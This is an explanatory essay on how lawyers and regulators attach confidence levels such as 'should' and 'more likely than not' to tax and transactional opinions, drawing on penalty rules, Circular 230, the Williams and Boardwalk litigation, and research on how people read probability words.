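A taxpayer can usually escape the section 6662 penalty by showing *reasonable cause* and good faith. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the most important factor is generally how hard the taxpayer tried to work out the correct tax. Hiring a professional can count as part of that effort. The Supreme Court observed in *Boyle* (1985) that courts had often accepted reliance on a lawyer or accountant even when the advice was wrong.

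The regulation sets minimum conditions for this defense. The adviser must have considered all the relevant facts, including the taxpayer's purposes for the transaction, and the law that applies to them. The advice can't rest on unreasonable assumptions, and the taxpayer can't have withheld a relevant fact. A taxpayer who relies on advice that a regulation is invalid must also have disclosed the position. Even when the taxpayer meets these conditions, the defense can fail if the taxpayer should have known that the adviser lacked the relevant expertise. The taxpayer's education and business experience also affect whether the defense succeeds.

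In one of the regulation's examples, a taxpayer gives a tax professional full details of some state and local taxes and deducts them after the professional says they are deductible. The taxpayer has reasonable cause if the advice met the conditions. In another example, a taxpayer invests in a company because a friend with no tax training says that investing in it nearly eliminated the friend's tax bill. The taxpayer asks no further questions and has no defense.

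Suppose the bakery didn't disclose its position and had only a reasonable basis for it. If it gave its heating records to a competent tax lawyer, who studied them and wrongly concluded that the deduction was valid, the \$20,000 penalty could fall to zero. If the bakery told the lawyer that it heated the silo all year when it did so for only six months, relying on the lawyer's advice would probably fail as a defense, however careful the lawyer was.

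For an ordinary deduction, the advice doesn't have to state a confidence level or take any particular form. The rules are stricter for a corporation defending a tax shelter on its legal merits. The position must have substantial authority, and the corporation must have reasonably believed that it was more likely than not correct. If that belief came from an adviser, it must rest on an opinion that "unambiguously states" that the position is more than 50 percent likely to be correct. A letter that only called the arguments "strong" wouldn't be enough.

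A corporation that meets these conditions can still be penalized if the shelter had no significant business purpose or if the tax benefits were unreasonably large compared with the investment.

Congress has also limited which opinions count for reportable transactions. A taxpayer can't use an opinion from certain advisers who helped organize or sell the deal, or from one whose fee depends on the tax benefits being upheld. Opinions that ignore relevant facts don't count either. These exclusions address the risk that an opinion's writer may be among those who gain most from a high confidence level.

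### Circular 230 and the covered-opinion rules

*Circular 230* is the Treasury's set of rules for lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS. The Treasury can suspend or disbar practitioners who break them. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, under *Duties and Restrictions Relating to Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service*.

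Practitioners may not willfully, recklessly or through gross incompetence advise a return position that lacks a reasonable basis or is unreasonable under section 6694. Positions in other papers sent to the IRS only have to be "not frivolous". Practitioners must also tell clients which penalties are reasonably likely to apply to a position and whether disclosure could avoid them. A client whose position has only a reasonable basis should therefore learn about the \$20,000 risk before filing.

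Section 10.37 covers written advice. The practitioner must:

- use reasonable factual and legal assumptions
- make reasonable efforts to find the relevant facts, and consider them
- avoid relying on other people's statements when that would be unreasonable
- relate the law to the facts
- ignore the chance that the IRS will never examine the return or raise the issue

Practitioners have no general duty to state a confidence level, but older rules required one for many opinions. In December 2004, the Treasury adopted detailed standards for "covered opinions", which grew out of a proposal on tax shelter opinions. The text appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards with respect to tax returns and documents, affidavits and other papers* (2010). Except in opinions of agreed limited scope, the practitioner had to state the likelihood of success on every significant tax issue and give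 reasons, or explain why no conclusion was possible. The opinion also needed an overall conclusion and separate sections for the factual assumptions and the client's statements. If an opinion was used to market a deal, it had to reach at least "more likely than not" on every significant issue and overall.

Under the rules, for many transactions, advice at "more likely than not" or above became a covered opinion unless it prominently warned that the client could not use it to avoid penalties. The warning needed its own section, in type at least as large as the rest. Practitioners responded by adding it to almost everything. The Federal Register (2014) describes disclaimers at the end of every email, including emails that contained no tax advice. Readers learn as little from a warning on every message as they would from an AI that labeled every answer "70 percent."

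The Treasury repealed the covered-opinion rules in June 2014. It said they had increased costs without necessarily improving the advice, and most commenters agreed. The Journal of Accountancy reported that practitioners widely considered the rules unworkable. The Treasury estimated that dropping the required disclosures alone would save at least \$5,333,200, based on 100,000 practitioners spending an average of eight minutes each, or about \$400 an hour. The estimate left out the many hours practitioners spent deciding whether the rules applied to a piece of advice.

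The repeal is a warning for anyone designing a compulsory scale, but it is weak evidence against confidence levels. The Treasury didn't compare the accuracy of opinions before and after 2004. It also removed the likelihood statements together with the formatting rules, the disclosures and the complicated tests for what was covered, so the repeal doesn't show which of them caused the trouble. The disclaimers are easier to explain, because a short warning let practitioners avoid a long list of duties.

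The 2014 rules also let advisers discuss the chance of a settlement, which the old rules required them to leave out when evaluating a tax issue. A client may well want to know that the IRS would probably settle for half. But for a reportable transaction, the taxpayer's "more likely than not" belief still can't take the chance of settlement into account, so the adviser has to keep the two estimates separate.

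As of August 6, 2026, section 10.37 had not changed since 2014. The Treasury proposed other amendments to Circular 230 in December 2024. Current Federal Tax Developments' *IRS Proposes Changes to Circular 230* (2024) reports that the amendments would add a duty of technological competence and replace the general ban on contingent fees with a narrower restriction. Neither was in the August 2026 text.

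### Booking the tax benefit

The "more likely than not" standard also limits the tax benefits that companies can report to investors. Under ASC 740, the American accounting standard for income taxes, a company may record the benefit of a tax position only if the position is more likely than not to succeed on its technical merits. The company must assume that the tax authority will examine the position and know all the relevant facts. If the position passes, the company calculates how much to record using the running total of probabilities that some practitioners want to borrow for tax opinions.

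Suppose the bakery publishes accounts under these standards and will either keep the whole \$100,000 or lose it all. At 55 percent, it records the full \$100,000 as a benefit. At 45 percent, it records nothing, even if it has substantial authority and can safely claim the deduction on its return. The expected benefit differs by only \$10,000, but reported profit differs by \$100,000. The bakery's managers would therefore have a strong reason to want an opinion just above 50 percent. The tax penalties would do little to discourage an adviser from overstating 45 percent as 55, because substantial authority already protects both the bakery and its preparer.

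## Confidence levels in securities offerings and mergers

Many opinions go to people who did not hire the lawyer. In a merger or a large loan, one side often insists on an opinion from the other side's lawyers before it will complete the deal, and a company selling shares to the public may have to publish one for investors. Some merger agreements name the confidence level the opinion has to reach, and the deal can collapse if the lawyers can't reach it.

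### Who asks for an opinion and who may rely on it

In the usual arrangement described in *Opinion Letters for Bankruptcy Lawyers* (Dreisewerd, Kruger and colleagues, 2019), a contract makes one party's duty to complete the deal depend on receiving a *closing opinion* from the other party's lawyers. For example, a lender might want the borrower's lawyers to confirm that the borrower legally exists and has properly authorized the loan. The lender treats the opinion as part of its own checks.

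In the New York City Bar Association's *Special Report on the Preparation of Substantive Consolidation Opinions* (2023), first published in 2009, two committees of lawyers stress that a substantive consolidation opinion supplies only the writer's professional judgment, so it doesn't make its conclusion true. Their model letter also bars anyone except the addressee from relying on the opinion.

Even a party to the deal may struggle to hold the other side's lawyers liable for their opinion. Dreisewerd and colleagues describe a Connecticut case in which investors said a law firm's opinion letter led them into a contract that cost them about \$13 million. The court dismissed the claims, partly because the investors had not adequately alleged that it was reasonable to rely on the other side's lawyer, but gave them 30 days to amend their complaint.

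In public offerings, by contrast, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, take the position that investors are entitled to rely on the legality and tax opinions that companies file. They therefore reject statements that an opinion is only for the company's board or "for informational purposes only". The SEC's *Legality and Tax Opinions in Registered Offerings* (2011), or Staff Legal Bulletin No. 19, sets out this position but isn't a binding rule. A lawyer may recommend that investors consult their own advisers, particularly about their personal circumstances, but can't use that recommendation to disclaim the opinion. A chatbot's routine advice to consult a professional could be either a legitimate recommendation of this kind or a way to disclaim its answer.

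Merger agreements often make a favorable tax opinion a closing condition. If the parties keep the right to waive that condition, SEC staff require a signed opinion before the share registration takes effect. The company must also promise to send shareholders new documents and ask them to vote again if it waives the condition and the tax consequences change materially.

### The duty to explain a lower level

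A company generally has to file a tax opinion if the tax consequences matter to investors and the company makes a claim about them. For example, a company needs an opinion if it describes its merger as tax-free, but not if it tells shareholders they will owe tax.

The writer, who can be a lawyer or an accountant, must reach a conclusion on each material tax consequence and give the basis for it. The staff reject the sentence "a preponderance of the tax consequences described is likely to occur" because it doesn't identify which consequences the writer means. Nobody could check such a sentence against later events, either.

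The writer may give a "should" or "more likely than not" opinion if no authority directly addresses the question, the authorities conflict or there is significant doubt. The writer must then explain why a "will" opinion isn't possible and describe the degree of uncertainty, and the company should warn investors about the risk. A writer who can't reach any conclusion must say so, explain why and discuss the possible outcomes.

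The explanation shows investors how strong the evidence behind an opinion is, which the level alone doesn't. For example, one "should" opinion might concern a question that no court has considered, while another concerns a question on which four courts have ruled for the taxpayer and one against. The two opinions have the same level even though their evidence differs in strength. An AI system could follow the same rule by giving a reason whenever it uses a level below its highest.

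The staff's own example of describing uncertainty is less helpful. They suggest that a writer could call it "possible but highly unlikely" that the IRS would disagree, which explains one unquantified phrase with another. The example also describes the chance that the IRS will object, whereas the tax scale assumes an objection and measures the taxpayer's chance of winning.

The staff also forbid writers to assume the answer. If the tax treatment depends on whether a business is a partnership, the writer can't begin with "Assuming the registrant is a partnership" and then explain how partnerships are taxed. Otherwise, a lawyer could give a "will" opinion on almost any question by assuming the hard part. Writers may make limited, reasonable assumptions about future conduct, for example that the parties will carry out an exchange as described.

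### Reasoned opinions in bankruptcy

Bankruptcy lawyers also signal doubt by including their analysis in an opinion. An ordinary closing opinion states a conclusion without analysis. When the question is difficult or uncertain, lawyers include their analysis and call the result a *reasoned opinion*, which alerts the recipient to have its own lawyers assess the argument. In a 1991 report quoted by the New York City Bar Association, the TriBar Opinion Committee, a group of bar representatives that publishes guidance on closing opinions, described the format as a way to communicate uncertainty "even if opining counsel is able to reach an unqualified conclusion".

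Lawyers give two common kinds of reasoned opinion when a lender sells its loans to a separate company it has set up to hold them. Investors in that company want its assets to be safe if the lender goes bankrupt. In a *true sale* opinion, the lawyer concludes that a court would treat the transfer as a sale and not as a loan. In a *non-consolidation* opinion, the lawyer concludes that a court would not pool the separate company's assets and debts with the lender's. Courts decide this case by case, using tests that vary among federal appeals courts, so non-consolidation opinions are always reasoned.

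Their conclusions nevertheless sound firm. In the bar association's model letter, the lawyer concludes that a bankruptcy court "would not" consolidate the two companies. The *Auditing Interpretations* of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees public companies' auditors, contain similar sample wording for both kinds of opinion. Auditors can treat this wording as persuasive evidence that the assets are beyond the reach of the lender's creditors, unless other evidence contradicts it. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Substantive Consolidation and the Need for Business Bankruptcy Expertise*, the accountants' professional institute required a proper non-consolidation opinion to conclude that a court "would not" consolidate.

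A tax lawyer with some doubt can use the weaker "should" instead of "will". A bankruptcy lawyer whose client needs a "would not" opinion for its accounts has less freedom to change the verb, so has to express the doubt in the reasoning. The bar association's model letter uses both "would" and "should", but the association doesn't rank them or give a percentage for either. The letter bases its "would not" conclusion partly on certain facts that "should establish" that the parent's creditors did not rely on the subsidiary's credit. A tax lawyer might read that "should" as a lower level of confidence, but the letter doesn't mark it as one.

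Using the format of an opinion to signal doubt has two weaknesses. An outsider could easily mistake several pages of case law for a sign of strength. And because every non-consolidation opinion is reasoned, the format doesn't help readers tell a safe arrangement from a risky one.

The "would not" also depends on assumptions about the future, chiefly that the two companies will keep their affairs separate. Suppose a lawyer is 98 percent sure that a court would not consolidate them if they do, but only 50 percent sure if they don't, and there is an 80 percent chance that they will. The overall chance of avoiding consolidation is

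$$0.8 \times 0.98 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.884$$

or about 88 percent. The opinion describes the 98 percent, but the investor bears the risk that remains at 88.

### A merger that depended on "should"

On September 28, 2015, two pipeline companies, Williams and Energy Transfer Equity, agreed to a merger worth about \$38 billion. Glasscock (2016), in *The Williams Companies, Inc. v. Energy Transfer Equity, L.P*, tells what happened next. (Sam Glasscock was the judge who heard the case in Delaware's Court of Chancery.)

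Williams was to merge into a new company, which would then make two exchanges with Energy Transfer:

- In the cash exchange, Energy Transfer would pay \$6.05 billion for about 19 percent of the new company's shares. The cash would go to Williams's former shareholders.
- In the asset exchange, the new company would give Energy Transfer the Williams assets in return for partnership units.

The companies wanted the asset exchange to be tax-free under section 721(a) of the tax code, which covers contributions of property to a partnership in return for an interest in it. Closing required a written opinion from Latham & Watkins, Energy Transfer's tax lawyers, that the exchange "should" qualify. Without it, either company could abandon the deal. Latham considered the question "fairly straightforward" at the time.

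Energy prices then fell sharply, and within a few months Energy Transfer's units had lost half to two-thirds of their value. The new company's shares would track those units, but the contract fixed both the cash payment and the number of shares. Energy Transfer now had to pay about \$6 billion for shares worth \$2 billion to \$3 billion, and it wanted to get out of the deal.

In March 2016, Energy Transfer's head of tax, Brad Whitehurst, told Latham about a possible tax problem. He later testified that until then he had believed the number of shares would vary with their price. Because the number was fixed, Energy Transfer would be overpaying by \$3 billion to \$4 billion in the cash exchange. The IRS might decide that the excess was a payment for Williams's assets, which would make the asset exchange a taxable sale. The possible tax was about \$1 billion, according to testimony.

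Latham was skeptical at first, but spent more than 1,000 hours on the question. On April 11, it told Energy Transfer that it could not give the opinion. Williams sued, arguing that Latham was acting in bad faith and that Energy Transfer had broken its promise to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to obtain the opinion.

### What "should" meant at trial

Glasscock called "should" a term of art in tax law. He defined "more likely than not" as at least a 51 percent chance that the position would be upheld, "should" as "quite likely" and "will" as "virtually certain". The ruling gives no percentage for "should". Timothy Fenn, a Latham tax partner, testified that the firm required "substantial certainty" for a "should" opinion. He said the case law had to be very good and any contrary authorities easy to distinguish.

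Practitioners have published different minimum probabilities for a "should" opinion, so a lawyer who put the chance at 65 percent could have cited one minimum to justify signing the opinion and another to justify refusing.

Several specialists analyzed the same exchange, and Glasscock compared their conclusions:

| Adviser | Working for | Could they say "should"? |
|---|---|---|
| Howard Abrams, law professor | Williams | Yes, with a position resembling "will" |
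| Cravath, Swaine & Moore | Williams | Yes, but apparently not "will" |
| Gibson, Dunn & Crutcher | Williams | A "weak-should", after first finding it "tough to get to a should" |
| Latham & Watkins | Energy Transfer | Yes at signing, no after the fall in prices |
| Morgan, Lewis & Bockius | Energy Transfer | No, even at the original prices |
| Ethan Yale, law professor | Energy Transfer | No, even at the original prices |

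Glasscock concluded from this range that the question was close and the transaction unusual. At the time of trial, each adviser's answer also supported its client's position. That doesn't prove bias, since companies in a lawsuit choose experts who support them, and a tax partner at another of Energy Transfer's law firms doubted parts of Latham's analysis. But these specialists disagreed on the confidence level despite sharing a vocabulary, and Gibson used a level, "weak-should," that isn't on the usual scale.

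The two companies later went to trial again over a \$410 million break-up fee. The Texas Lawbook reported testimony that a "will" opinion was the most brazen kind and carried the greatest risk of a negligence claim if the lawyer was wrong. "Should" opinions were more common in deals.

### Good faith and the appeal

The companies chose to rely on Latham's opinion about whether the exchange qualified, rather than ask a court, an arbitrator or an independent academic. Glasscock therefore declined to decide the tax question. The test was whether Latham had refused in good faith, that is, based on its own expert judgment about the facts.

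Glasscock was suspicious because Latham had changed its mind just when its client wanted a way out. But the reversal publicly embarrassed the firm, and he thought the damage to its reputation outweighed anything it could gain by pleasing one client. He also found the Latham partners' testimony convincing. Morgan Lewis had independently reached the same answer, though for a different reason. Its lead lawyer on the matter, a former colleague of Whitehurst's, testified to never having understood Latham's theory. Cravath had proposed two ways to restructure the deal, but Latham concluded that neither would let it give the opinion.

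On June 24, 2016, Glasscock ruled that Latham had acted in good faith and that Energy Transfer could end the merger if Latham still couldn't give the opinion by the June 28 deadline.

Glasscock tested what would be called faithfulness in an AI system, which is whether the confidence level Latham was willing to state matched what its lawyers actually believed. He left open whether they were right. Latham's refusal also removed the best chance of finding out, because the IRS can't challenge an exchange that never takes place. Anyone checking closing opinions faces the same problem. Some deals may later fail in court if lawyers sign too readily, but there are no outcomes to count for deals that overly cautious lawyers stop.

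The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in March 2017 but for different reasons, as FindLaw's *The Williams Companies, Inc. v. Energy Transfer Equity, L.P* shows. Glasscock had looked for evidence that Energy Transfer obstructed Latham. The majority held that this was too narrow, because the contract required Energy Transfer to take all reasonable steps to obtain the opinion. There was evidence that it had not done so. For example, it hadn't negotiated the problem directly with Williams, and it had publicly announced that Latham couldn't give the opinion.

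If Energy Transfer had broken its promise, it also had the burden of proving that the breach did not materially contribute to Latham's refusal. The majority decided the company had met that burden. In a footnote, Glasscock had found no sign that anything Energy Transfer did or failed to do had contributed to the refusal, apart from drawing Latham's attention to the problem. Williams no longer disputed Latham's good faith.

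One justice dissented and would have ordered a new trial. The justice accepted that the Latham lawyer might honestly have been unable to give the opinion, but argued that the court needed to ask why. Energy Transfer had told Morgan Lewis not to talk to Latham. Williams's lawyers learned of the problem only after two weeks, and Energy Transfer made Latham's position public six days later, which made it much harder for Latham to change its mind. Some people at Latham had thought that one of Cravath's proposals would help, though perhaps not enough. On this view, a lawyer can state a confidence level that matches what the lawyer believes, even when the client has improperly influenced that belief.

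## Whether fixed levels make professional opinions accurate

Tax lawyers have to choose a confidence level and may have to defend it in court. That could make them more careful without making them more accurate. The best evidence would be a record of how often opinions at each level prove right, but nobody has published one, so arguments about accuracy rely on theory, a few experiments and some notorious cases.

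### The case that estimating improves advice

Ventry and Borden argue that the duty to estimate probabilities improves tax advice. Other lawyers can argue nearly any point that isn't frivolous, and many of their ethics rules are only aspirational, but the Treasury's rules for tax advisers are mandatory, with one exception. State bar boards are short of money and discipline lawyers inconsistently, whereas the Treasury's Office of Professional Responsibility has embraced its power to prosecute misconduct.

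Their main claim concerns method. An adviser who has to rate a position must revise the rating when something new turns up. Ventry and Borden compare this to Bayesian reasoning and argue that it protects advisers from psychological biases and bad incentives. In Bayesian terms, each new piece of evidence $E$ changes the odds that a position is correct:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\Pr(E \mid \text{correct})}{\Pr(E \mid \text{incorrect})}$$

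Suppose an adviser gives the bakery's silo deduction an even chance and then finds a favorable court decision. If such a decision is twice as likely when the deduction is valid as when it isn't, the odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. An adviser eager to please the bakery might judge it three times as likely and arrive at 75 percent. If a "should" opinion requires at least 70 percent, only the eager adviser can sign one.

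Both advisers followed the method correctly. Bayes' rule determines how to use the ratio, but the adviser has to supply it, and no regulation specifies what ratio to assign to a trial court decision. The duty to estimate may still help an adviser who would otherwise have overlooked an adverse case, though it helps less when the adviser has read everything and wants a particular answer.

### What it means for a position to be "correct"

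A tax position is correct, for penalty purposes, if a court would uphold it. Sarah Lawsky's *Probably?* (2009) asks what the probability of being correct could mean. It could be a frequency, like the 2 percent of a factory's bulbs that fail. But the bakery's case will go to court once at most, and it's unclear which other cases to count. They could be disputes about silos, baking machinery or deductions in general, and each group would give a different percentage.

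Lawsky, a law professor, concludes that these probabilities are best read as statements of the speaker's belief. Tax law is especially hard to predict because courts sometimes use general doctrines against tax avoidance to disallow arrangements that follow the letter of the statute.

A lawyer's beliefs can still be well or badly calibrated, although no single case can show which. Under Lawsky's reading, calibration can therefore be checked if enough of the positions reach a court.

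If the number is a belief, Lawsky also has a reason to support strict rules about the content of opinions. The rules can improve the belief by making the adviser gather information, justify the conclusion and guard against overconfidence. Ventry and Borden make a similar argument.

More precision could reduce compliance, however. Lawsky suggests that making tax law more predictable might have this effect if taxpayers dislike uncertainty. A taxpayer might avoid a deduction with an unknown chance of success but claim one with a known 40 percent chance, just as people avoid the marbles whose proportions they don't know.

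Another law professor, Michael Doran, objects that the penalty standards are too lenient. A taxpayer with substantial authority for a deduction can claim it without disclosing it, even if the taxpayer's own adviser expects it to lose. If a perfectly calibrated adviser approved 100 deductions, each with a 45 percent chance of being correct, 55 of them would be wrong on the tax returns even though the adviser's opinions were accurate.

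One alternative is to penalize every position that fails, however strong it looked, which would be cheaper to administer. This would also remove one of the main reasons to buy an opinion at a particular level, since no level would protect the buyer from the penalty. Lawsky replies that fault-based penalties may work better if lawmakers and taxpayers systematically disagree about which positions are correct.

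### Experiments on stricter standards

In two experiments, tax practitioners' decisions were just as aggressive under a numerical threshold for disclosure as under a vaguer, less strict verbal one. With the verbal threshold, practitioners used the looseness of the words to justify aggressive reporting. They could not do that with the numerical threshold, so they took a more generous view of the evidence instead.

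For example, an adviser might say that a weak position has a "realistic possibility" of success. If the rule changes to "at least 40 percent", the adviser might reread the same cases and estimate the chance at 42 percent, just enough to meet the new threshold.

The theory of motivated reasoning predicts this. As *The Impact of Rule Precision, Information Ambiguity, and Conflicting Incentives* describes it, people who gain from aggressive reporting will exploit anything malleable, whether an imprecise rule or ambiguous information. A numerical threshold makes the rule more precise but leaves the information ambiguous. It should still help with a different problem, which is that auditors interpret the same probability phrase differently, as Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson reported in 1994.

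The experiments are the most direct evidence against the claim that fixing the words makes them reliable, but they measured how aggressively people reported, not how well calibrated they were. Practitioners who reread the evidence might have been too cautious the first time. The result also depends on an incentive to reach the threshold. An adviser with no stake in the answer might just apply the number, and so might a language model, unless its training had rewarded it for sounding sure.

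### Shelter opinions

Around 2000, accounting and law firms sold many tax shelters to rich clients, often with an opinion that the tax benefits were "more likely than not" to hold up. Buyers hoped to use the opinion as a defense against penalties. In 2005, the accounting firm KPMG admitted to a fraud that had generated at least \$11 billion in phony tax losses and agreed to pay \$456 million. The law firm Jenkens & Gilchrist closed in 2007 after agreeing to pay a \$76 million penalty over its own shelters.

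These firms already had a duty to estimate, because since 1982 the ABA had told lawyers who wrote opinions on marketed shelters to state whether the main tax benefits would probably be realized. Ventry and Borden could answer that this was a weakly enforced ethics opinion and that the Treasury's detailed rules came later. But then any improvement would be due to enforcement, and fixed words alone would not be enough.

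Mass-produced opinions also complicate any count of failures. If a firm sells one tax shelter to 200 clients with nearly identical letters, one flaw in the legal argument undermines all 200. Treating them as 200 independent forecasts would greatly overstate how much they reveal about the firm's judgment.

A custom-made opinion can have the same weakness. In 1999, a packaging company called Chesapeake, later renamed Canal, put its tissue business into a joint venture and took out a large sum in cash. PricewaterhouseCoopers charged a fixed fee of \$800,000 for its opinion that the arrangement "should" not count as a taxable sale. In *Canal Corp. v. Commissioner* (2010), the U.S. Tax Court held that it was a sale and upheld a penalty of about \$36.7 million. The court thought it unreasonable to rely on an adviser who had helped plan the deal and whose opinion rested on doubtful assumptions.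 It also suspected that the firm could not have charged that fee for a less confident opinion.

### The Boardwalk opinion

The best-documented account of lawyers working toward a required confidence level comes from a dispute over gas pipelines. Their opinion predicted regulated prices and didn't use the tax scale, but they faced pressures similar to those on tax lawyers.

The conglomerate Loews formed Boardwalk Pipeline Partners in 2005 and sold units in it to the public. The partnership agreement let Boardwalk's general partner, which Loews controlled, buy back the public's units under certain conditions. One condition was a lawyer's opinion that Boardwalk's tax status was "reasonably likely" to have a material adverse effect on the maximum rates its pipelines could charge.

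In March 2018, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which sets pipelines' maximum rates, proposed to stop letting pipeline partnerships count an income tax allowance among their costs. It left open how to treat their deferred taxes, which could offset the change. Boardwalk's executives expected little effect on rates. A pipeline's maximum rate changes only after a formal proceeding called a rate case, and an expert working for the opinion's authors thought a rate case was unlikely.

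Loews wanted the opinion anyway and turned to Mike Rosenwasser, a partner at the law firm Baker Botts who had drafted the buyback clause in 2005. *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (Traynor, 2025) describes the reasoning that removing the tax allowance would lower a pipeline's maximum rates, because those rates depend on the pipeline's costs and the allowance is one of them.

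This argument left out the rate case. In an early draft of the opinion, the lawyers assumed that the pipelines would start rate cases themselves, even though that would have meant asking to charge less. In a later draft, they replaced this with the assumption that the pipelines charged every customer the maximum rate, although they knew that most customers paid less. In the final opinion, they also assumed that FERC would not amend its policy.

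Leaving out an unlikely step can turn a weak forecast into a strong one. If there were a 20 percent chance of a rate case and an 80 percent chance that it would lead to a material cut, the overall chance would be

$$0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.16$$

or 16 percent. An opinion that assumes the lower rates will apply has only the 80 percent left to consider. (These figures are invented. The opinion itself gave no such breakdown.)

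The lawyers also had to interpret the contract's wording. They were unsure what "reasonably likely" meant, and Rosenwasser decided to "call it more likely than not". They had no fixed meaning for "material" either. Another law firm, Richards Layton, believed that a fall of 12 or 13 percent would probably qualify, while lawyers at a third firm, Skadden, thought 11 percent was probably too small. The financial model showed a fall of 11.68 percent for one of the pipelines. The final opinion treated a reduction of more than 10 percent as enough.

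Meanwhile, Boardwalk told FERC publicly that it could not correctly assess the effect of the proposal until the deferred tax question was settled. Rosenwasser underlined that passage in a printed copy. Baker Botts delivered its opinion on June 29, and Skadden advised that Loews's side could reasonably accept it. The purchase closed on July 18 for about \$1.5 billion. Within a day, FERC announced final decisions that had no ascertainable effect on Boardwalk's maximum rates.

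Former unitholders sued, and the trial judge found in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (Laster, 2021) that the lawyers had used "goal-directed reasoning" to produce a contrived opinion and had not given it in good faith. He awarded almost \$690 million in damages. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that award in 2022 because the partnership agreement protected the general partner, which had relied on Skadden's advice.

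The same court returned to the case in December 2025. By then Loews's side was arguing that the first opinion didn't need to be in good faith as long as a second firm had called it acceptable. Traynor, writing for the majority, rejected this as a way around the *Williams* merger decision, which had required the lawyer's honest and independent judgment. The majority upheld Laster's finding of bad faith and concluded that the buyback had breached the agreement. It also endorsed a duty to give a "fair and objective" opinion, a standard leaders of several lawyers' groups had urged it to confirm, according to *The Latest Bandera Decision* (2026).

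Two of the five justices dissented. According to the law firm Morris James (2026), they thought it was enough that the lawyers had given the opinion in good faith, based on their own understanding of the clause. So judges disagreed about whether the opinion was honest, even with the full record in front of them.

The Delaware Supreme Court's latest ruling, on January 20, 2026, confirmed that the trial court must reconsider whether Loews wrongfully interfered with the partnership agreement, and added to that review a claim that the buyback unjustly enriched Loews. The general partner remains protected from damages, but Loews may not be. Loews's chief executive, Tisch (2026), called the litigation "deeply frustrating and potentially highly consequential" in *Loews Corporation Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Remarks*.

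The failed forecast alone would not have shown that the opinion was unsound, because even well-calibrated "more likely than not" opinions can often turn out wrong. The courts looked at how Baker Botts had reached its conclusion. They could do so because the firm had signed a written opinion that stated its level of confidence and listed its assumptions, and because they had the surrounding drafts, notes and emails. An opinion that can be examined this way has an advantage over an anonymous "may". But examining this one took a four-day trial with 14 live witnesses and 1,978 exhibits, and the litigation has continued for more than seven years.

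### Why nobody knows how often "should" opinions are right

Famous failures are a poor guide to the failure rate, since people seldom sue over an opinion that worked. Measuring the rate would require a large sample of opinions and a court ruling on the question each one addressed. Most opinions are private, and few of the positions they cover reach a judge.

Suppose law firms write 1,000 "should" opinions. The IRS examines 5 percent of the positions, challenges half of those and settles four disputes in five. That leaves five cases for the courts. If the taxpayers win three, their success rate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 percent. That range is consistent with almost any meaning of "should" that practitioners have proposed. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 percentage points would take about 350 independent court decisions.

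Nobody found out whether the 975 positions that the IRS never challenged were correct, so they don't count as successes. A firm that counted them anyway could claim that only two of its 1,000 opinions had failed.

Opinions are also hard to score when a case settles. If the IRS lets the bakery keep 60 percent of its deduction, the bakery may have had a 60 percent chance of winning, or both sides may have wanted to avoid legal fees. Even a court's decision may not show whether the opinion was accurate, because the judge may find different facts from those the opinion was based on.

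Even a large number of court decisions could mislead, because the cases that reach judgment aren't a random sample. Imagine that 800 of the 1,000 positions have an 80 percent chance of success and the other 200 have a 50 percent chance, so the true average is 74 percent. If the IRS takes 1 in 100 of the strong positions to court and 1 in 10 of the weak ones, the courts will decide 8 strong cases and 20 weak ones. The expected success rate is then

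$$\frac{8 \times 0.80 + 20 \times 0.50}{28} \approx 0.59$$

or 59 percent, which makes the lawyers look overconfident. The bias could also run the other way. If taxpayers settle their weak cases and fight only the strong ones, the lawyers will look better than they are. Without knowing how cases were selected, a checker can't tell which way to correct the figure.

Software that predicts court rulings might fill some of the gaps. The Canadian company Blue J sells a tool that uses past tax decisions to predict how a court would rule on new facts. A firm could run its old opinions through such a tool and check whether the "should" positions scored higher than the "more likely than not" ones. That would be some evidence that the levels are informative, even for positions the IRS never examined. It would be weaker evidence of calibration, because the software is trained on the same unrepresentative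 set of disputes that reached a judge.

A better test would use decided cases. Researchers could give lawyers the facts and the authorities available at the time, withhold the outcomes, and ask for a confidence level on each case. They could then score the answers, much as researchers have scored intelligence forecasts. The lawyers would have to be unfamiliar with the cases, and the results would apply mainly to the kinds of disputes that go to court. The lawyers would also have no client who needed a particular answer, so to measure the effect of that pressure, the researchers would have to pay some of them only if they gave a "should" opinion.

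## How people interpret probability words and act on them

When a lawyer uses "should" to express an estimate, even an excellent estimate helps the client only if the client reads the word roughly as the lawyer meant it. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people interpret probability words, mostly everyday ones that no institution has defined. They typically give people a list of words and ask what percentage each one brings to mind.

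Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compiled the averages from 20 of these studies, covering 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The averages for most expressions were fairly close despite differences in the participants' jobs and instructions, and Mosteller and Youtz suggested using these averages to give the words fixed meanings.

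They also found that adding "very", or a negation such as "un-", roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale. If a reader takes "likely" to mean 70 percent, which is 30 points below certainty, then "very likely" should mean about 85 percent, 15 points below certainty, and "unlikely" about 15 percent. Other results are close to these predictions. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of lay people and calculated an average of 84 percent for "very likely". *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities* (Lichtenstein and Newman, 1967) tested 41 phrases on 188 people and put "quite likely" at 79 percent and "quite unlikely" at 11, close to the 10.5 that the rule predicts from the 79 percent figure.

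The probabilities people assign to "likely" and "unlikely" do not add up to 100 percent. Someone told that tomorrow is "likely" to be dry might be 70 percent confident of a dry day, but 85 percent confident if told that rain is "unlikely". A forecaster who treats the two statements as equivalent will give two different forecasts without noticing.

"Possible" was an exception to the general agreement. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that people split into two groups, one putting it near zero and the other near 50 percent, so the average of about 37 percent describes neither. The first group presumably takes "possible" to mean only that something can't be ruled out, while the second takes it to mean there is a real chance.

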